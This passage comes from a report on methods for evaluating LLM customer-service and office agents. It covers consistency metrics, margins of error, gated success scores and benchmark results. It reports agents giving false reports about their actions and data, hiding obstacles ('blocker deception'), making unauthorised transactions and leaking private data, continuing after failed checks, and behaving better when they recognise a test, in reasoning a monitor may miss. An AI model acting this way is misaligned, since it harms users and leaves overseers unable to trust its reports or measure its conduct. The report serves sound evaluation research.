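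The finding on consistency depends on an unusual formula, which scores each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The predictable airline agent would score 1 and the erratic one 0.36. The formula is designed to ignore ability, so an agent that improves from 10% to 90% success on every task keeps the same score, 0.64, while its pass^5 rises from almost zero to 0.59. Agents can therefore become much more dependable even if their consistency scores stay flat.

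Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to do a task. The formula may also explain the result, because a weak model that fails most tasks every time gets a high consistency score. Evaluators should also report pass^k, to show whether the consistent results are successes.

All 15 models are older than GPT-6 Astra, whose five OSWorld runs would score 0.97 on this formula. Consistency may have improved since, but nobody has yet used this measure to compare the older and newer models on the same tasks.

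Rabanser and colleagues also argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the less people supervise it. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful if a programmer reviews its suggestions, while a customer-service agent that is right equally often acts on its mistakes. The principle is sound, but it assumes that reviewers catch errors, and the programmers who used GitHub Copilot often missed them.

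### Varied users and wider margins of error

Repeating a task twenty times with one simulated customer doesn't show how an agent would perform with other customers. Older evaluations included some variety in callers because they needed people to make the calls, which the Communicator programme collected for six months. People evaluating agents with simulated customers have to vary those customers deliberately.

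In a small test of older models, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reworded requests and added distractions and mid-task corrections, and successes with Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 155 of 160 runs to 141. Bogavelli and colleagues gave their simulated callers a French accent, which lowered task completion by an average of 10 percentage points for voice agents that first transcribe speech into text, as the old telephone systems did. Adding background noise brought the loss to 19 points. The accent did not significantly reduce accuracy for agents that process sound directly. Accents, like the dialect difference among American participants, affect some customers every time, so an agent that looks perfectly consistent with one caller may fail another.

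A better design gives every task to several users and repeats each pairing a few times. If the agent always succeeds with one user and always fails with another, it has trouble with a kind of user. If it sometimes fails with both, the failures come from variability in the agent or the simulator.

The margin of error also has to account for repeated runs of the same task. Thinkingbox ran each task 20 times, producing 10,140 conversations per model. Twenty runs of one refund task are weak evidence about a different task, so Li and colleagues used a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 results together. This gives margins on average success of ±3.1 percentage points for Kimi-K3 and ±4.0 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with about ±1 if all the conversations were treated as independent.

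With a single run per task, the margin of error would have been about ±4.3 points for either model. Running every task 19 more times barely narrowed the margin for GPT-6 Astra's average. Evaluators should write more tasks to get a more precise average, and use repeated runs to measure pass^k.

Users should also be treated as a sample. The t-test that Walker and colleagues ran on their sixteen invented users treats them as a sample of possible callers. When each person holds several conversations, that person's results are similar. If 40 people do four tasks each and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the 160 conversations give only about as much information as 100 independent ones. The bootstrap should then redraw people as well as tasks. With only one simulated customer, repeated runs cannot give a margin of error for the airline's other customers, because there is nobody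 else to draw.

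## Unsafe detours on the way to a completed task

Measures of reliability such as pass^k measure only how often an agent reaches the goal. An airline agent that charges every customer before the customer agrees can therefore have a perfect pass^k, as long as it charges the right amounts.

Evaluators of dialogue systems rarely had to distinguish harm from task failure. The most harm a travel system could do was to make a wrong booking, which already counted as a failure because its slot values did not match the answer key. PARADISE therefore had no separate measure of harm. An LLM agent can complete its task and still do harm along the way, so a success rate no longer covers harm.

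### Four kinds of detour

Unsafe detours fall into four kinds, and a single act can belong to more than one:

- Breaking a company rule, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket or opening a customer's record without checking their identity.
- Acting without authority, which means doing something the rules allow but the user has not approved, such as charging a $50 fee before the customer agrees to it.
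- Side effects on other people or data, such as cancelling another passenger's reservation or emailing one customer's address to another.
- False reports, in which the agent tells the user or a colleague something untrue about what it did, what it found or what the rules say. The "Gold member" note is an example.

A turn count reveals none of these, and skipping a required step even improves it. The other two standard measures each reveal some of them:

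| Detour | Final database check | Satisfaction survey |
|---|---|---|
| Broken company rule | Reveals a forbidden change to the records, but not a skipped identity check | Rarely reveals it, because the customer often benefits |
| Action without authority | Misses it if the customer would have agreed anyway, since the records end up the same | Reveals it if the customer notices and minds |
| Side effect | Reveals changes within the database, but not an email or damage to another system | Misses harm to anyone except the customer |
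| False report | Misses it, unless the key includes the fact in question | Reveals it only if the customer finds out before answering |

To find the rest, an evaluator has to read the conversation and the log of tool calls.

### Auditing the steps in τ-bench

Cao and colleagues found the "Gold member" note in this way. They evaluate an agent on four axes:

- Utility is task success, judged by the benchmark's own criterion.
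- Efficiency covers turns, time, tokens and tool calls, and whether the agent avoided redundant calls.
- Interaction quality covers how many messages the user had to write and how long the agent's messages were. It also covers whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes, answered every question, kept a professional tone, referred to the right account and protected personal data.
- Procedural integrity covers whether the agent obeyed the company's rules, described those rules correctly, did what it said it had done, and reported data as its tools had returned them.

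Utility, efficiency and interaction quality roughly correspond to task success, dialogue cost and user satisfaction in PARADISE, although an LLM judge, rather than the user, rates the interaction. Procedural integrity has no counterpart in PARADISE.

Cao and colleagues then apply a gate, a rule that cancels a success if the agent fails any of six yes-or-no checks:

gated success = success × rules obeyed × rules described correctly × actions reported correctly × data reported correctly × wishes respected × questions answered

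Every term is 1 or 0, so one failed check makes the whole product 0.

GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every airline and retail task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 also judged the attempts. It read the company rules, the answer key and the full transcript, and identified the turn where each violation occurred.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
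|---|---|---|---|
| Retail success | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail success, gated | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Retail successes with a violation | 27% | 56% | 76% |
| Airline success | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline success, gated | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| Airline successes with a violation | 27% | 38% | 78% |

Gating reverses the ranking of Kimi and Mistral on retail tasks. It also sharply lowers reliability on those tasks, with GPT-5's pass^4 falling from 58% to 24% and the other two models' falling below 5%.

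The older measures would have been misleading here. On airline tasks, Mistral was the fastest, at 26 seconds per conversation, and answered customers' questions most completely, but it reported data accurately in only 45% of conversations. GPT-5 took 147 seconds but reported data accurately in 99%.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline conversations in which the judge had found a violation. These contained 178 violations, about two-thirds of them false statements about the rules, the data or the agent's own actions. GPT-5's most common violation was breaking a rule, for instance by offering compensation the rules did not allow. Kimi's was misstating the rules, and it once invented a 48-hour window for free cancellation. Mistral's was getting the data wrong, and in one conversation it quoted a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542.

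### How far to trust the violation counts

Cao and colleagues checked the judge in three ways. For tool calls that the judge flagged as unnecessary or forbidden, a program checked each call against the answer key and confirmed that it was surplus in 215 of 238 cases. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen findings of other kinds. They also confirmed a real problem in 124 of the 131 airline conversations.

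These checks show that most of the violations the judge found were real, but not how many it missed. LLM judges can miss many violations, and GPT-5 was judging its own conversations as well as those of the other two models. If it was more lenient with itself, part of its lead over them is an artefact of the judging. The checks could not reveal this because they covered only the conversations GPT-5 had flagged.

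Some of the violations also point to faults in the benchmark. Mistral cancelled one reservation for a reason the rules don't allow, yet passed the database check, so the answer key presumably contained the same forbidden cancellation. This is plausible given how many airline keys were wrong.

In other cases the simulated customer was at fault. One customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket, then to change it, then to insure it. The agent correctly refused all three and offered a new flight. The customer accepted, but put the marker that ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. It passed because the database was unchanged, and would have failed if it had made the booking that the customer wanted. (The agent had also tried to transfer her to a human colleague after she had explicitly refused, so the judge had one good reason to object.)

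The violations differ greatly in severity. In one, Kimi told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified but didn't mention the exception for cabin upgrades. This omission fails the gate just as a wrong refund would, and Cao and colleagues suggest that future work grade violations by risk. Their figures of 27% to 78% are best read as the share of successes that involved any violation, whether or not it harmed anyone.

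### Harm as one more dialogue cost

PARADISE fits the weights in its performance function to user satisfaction, so adding a count of violations as another dialogue cost may not penalize harm. A customer who receives a forbidden refund is probably delighted, so the fitted weights could make violations raise the performance score.

Even when violations upset users, a regression may not detect the effect because violations are rare. Suppose a violation lowers satisfaction by 10 points on the 8-to-40 survey, scores have a standard deviation of 6, and one conversation in 100 contains a violation. Violations then explain less than 3% of the variance in satisfaction. A trial of 100 conversations would contain about one violation, so the effect would probably not be statistically significant, and the evaluator would drop harm from the function.

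Someone at the company therefore has to choose the weight. Suppose agent A completes 95 of 100 tasks but issues an unauthorised refund in 10 of those 95, and agent B completes 88 without any violation. If each violation subtracts *w* successes, A scores 95 − 10*w* and B scores 88, so A scores higher whenever *w* is below 0.7. With a gate, A's 10 tasks with violations count as failures, so A scores 85 and B scores higher.

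In this example, the gate is equivalent to setting *w* to 1, because each violation cancels one success. An agent that completed all 100 tasks, again with 10 unauthorised refunds, would score 90 and beat B. Under the gate, an agent can't make up for a violation within the same conversation, but it can still do so by completing more tasks in other conversations.

An airline that considers unauthorised refunds unacceptable needs a limit for the agent as a whole. For instance, it could decide not to deploy an agent that makes them in more than one conversation in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets this limit takes about 3,000 conversations without a violation.

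Gated success also doesn't count harm in failed conversations. If A had wrongly cancelled a reservation in each of its five failures, its gated score would still be 85, the same as if it had apologised and given up. Evaluators should report violations as a share of all conversations, not only of successful ones.

### When to use weights and when to use gates

The best argument for weights is that violations differ in severity, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions, had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation, and used an automatic monitor to rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

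The monitor found misbehaviour of severity 1 or 2 in 13.62% of the tasks, and of severity 3 in 34 tasks, or 0.063%. A gate that failed every task with any misbehaviour would reject about one task in seven, while a gate at severity 3 would reject about one in 1,600. A gated score therefore means little unless the evaluator states the threshold.

A second argument for weights is that judges make mistakes, and false alarms add up when a gate has several checks. If each of six checks wrongly fails 2% of clean conversations, and the errors are independent, the gate rejects 11% of clean conversations. A perfect agent's gated pass^4 would be only 62%. Judges can also miss violations. If the judge overlooks four of A's ten unauthorised refunds, A's gated score rises to 89 and A overtakes B. Weighted scores contain the same errors, but an evaluator can give an unreliable check less weight.

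The argument for gates is that speed or a higher success rate should not make up for certain acts, such as opening a stranger's record. If a weighted score gives one point for a success and subtracts half a point for a violation, an agent still gains half a point whenever an unauthorised refund turns a failure into a completed task. A developer who trains agents on that score will get more unauthorised refunds. A gate removes this gain by scoring the task 0, but an honest failure also scores 0. For the honest failure to score higher, the penalty for a violation must be larger than the points for the success it produces.

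A reasonable compromise is to fail any run whose log shows a serious act that a program can reliably detect, such as charging a card before the customer agrees or opening a record before checking identity. False statements need a judge's interpretation, so the evaluator can count them by severity and publish the counts next to the success rate for readers to weigh themselves.

Companies can also apply a gate to a whole model. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI scrapped the release because the model did not meet safety standards. If the report is right, OpenAI did not let any gains in ability offset the deception.

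### Carrying on after a failed check

Many detours begin when an agent finds information showing that it should stop but continues anyway. The agent that wrote "Gold member" had already looked up the customer's membership and found that it was regular. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in factory data analysis.

The benchmark has 97 tasks based on Lean Six Sigma, a quality-improvement method with strict rules about which analyses may follow which results. For example, an agent has to test the measuring gauge first. If the gauge contributes more than 30% of the variation, or can't distinguish at least five categories, any analysis that depends on the measurements is invalid. The agent isn't told which condition will fail, so it has to find out and then decide whether to continue, take another route or stop.

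Peng and colleagues created paired versions of 40 such decisions. The agent is at the same point in the project in both versions, but the data pass the test in one and fail it in the other. An agent that always stops would do as badly as one that never stops. The 13 models tested chose correctly in 92% of cases where they should continue, but in only 19% of cases where they should stop or take another route. On the 18 tasks that required another route, the best agent got 4 right and ten agents got none.

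In 174 of these roughly 550 errors, the agent had reported the correct test result before running an analysis that the result ruled out, so it had not misunderstood the data. Such an analysis does harm only if someone relies on it, so Peng and colleagues also had experts review a sample of the final reports. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course, with a margin from 31% to 61%.

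The standard instructions didn't mention that stopping could count as completing the task, which may explain some of the results. When the instructions explicitly allowed stopping, the top-ranked agent stopped or changed course in 79% of the cases where it should have, up from 23%, but it continued in only 67% of the cases where it should have, down from 82%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% at stopping or changing course, without continuing less often when it should. Twelve of the 13 models remained below 50% on that measure.

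DMAIC-Bench combines weights and a gate in one score:

reward = quality × (1 − misuse) × integrity

Quality combines the choice of methods, numerical accuracy and correct decisions about when to continue. Misuse runs from 0 to 1 and lowers the reward in proportion to the statistical assumptions the agent violated. Integrity is 0 if the agent obtained data it was not allowed to have, and 1 otherwise. This division is sensible, but no agent in the reported runs accessed forbidden data, so integrity never lowered the reward.

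The combined score also hides the most important result, which is that permission to stop made the top agent much better at stopping and worse at continuing. Its rate of correct decisions to stop or change course more than tripled, yet its average reward rose only from 0.66 to 0.72.

### Improper actions and unreported obstacles

OpenAI's tests of simulated office work report each kind of harm separately. The agents used email, messaging, web browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions about when to get the user's approval:

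| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rate for each kind presumably covers only the tasks that could provoke it, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate for transactions is twice its overall rate. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke such behavior, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

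Instructions to ask first greatly reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions but made no real difference to how often GPT-6 Astra sent out private data. A model may identify a purchase as needing approval but fail to detect private data in an attachment, and a rule about confirmation can't help when the data goes undetected.

These figures measure only harm, so an agent that did nothing would score a perfect 0%. Violation rates and completion rates should therefore be reported together.

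OpenAI also tested for false reports. On coding tasks chosen to elicit them, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave that out of its final message.

The next version improved on one kind of detour but got worse on another. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models, released in November 2026, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced it.

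These two changes could have cancelled out in a single weighted score, even though they affect users differently. Fewer improper actions mean less damage, but a user who doesn't know that a file was missing has no reason to check the result. An evaluator can easily test whether an assistant discloses such problems by removing a file or disabling a tool and then reading the final message.

### When the agent recognises a test

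Studies of the Pittsburgh bus line found that people behave differently when they know they are taking part in an experiment. The dialogue systems in those studies could not tell when they were being tested, but LLM agents sometimes can. If an agent behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its measured violation rate will be too low.

In the simulated coding sessions, OpenAI searched the reasoning each model wrote before acting for signs that it recognised a test. GPT-6 Astra showed such signs in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions with real employees. GPT-6 Astra had committed about half as many severe violations as GPT-5.6 Sol, and recognising the test might have explained the difference. But when OpenAI removed every session in which either model showed these signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe violations.

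This is reassuring only if the written reasoning reveals most cases of recognition. Suppose an agent commits a violation in 3% of the tasks it believes are real and never in a task it recognises as a test. The measured rate would be 2.7% if it recognises 10% of tests, but only 0.3% if it recognises 90%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The monitor that counted the violations relied on the same reasoning, so it may have missed some violations too.

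Test recognition seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. He argues that similar scores on alignment tests therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, but the scores alone can't establish this, because nobody knows how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

An agent could also behave worse if it believes it is being tested. Suppose testers tell an agent that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to real systems. If the agent believes the testers and ignores signs that the systems are real, it may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Checking the final state inside the test environment would not reveal any damage outside it.

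More realistic tests are harder for an agent to recognize. OpenAI started its simulations from real sessions, and a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Evaluators can also measure the effect of recognition directly by running the same tasks with two sets of instructions, one stating that the customers are real and the other that the agent is in a test. If the violation rates differ, the agent's behavior depends on whether it believes the customers are real.

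The most informative comparison is between test results and real use. OpenAI runs a similar monitor on GPT-6 Astra's work with tools for outside customers. An airline could likewise apply its test checks to a sample of live conversations. If violations are clearly more common there than in tests with similar requests, the tests are underestimating harm. The agent may recognise that it is being tested, or real customers may ask for things the testers did not think of.
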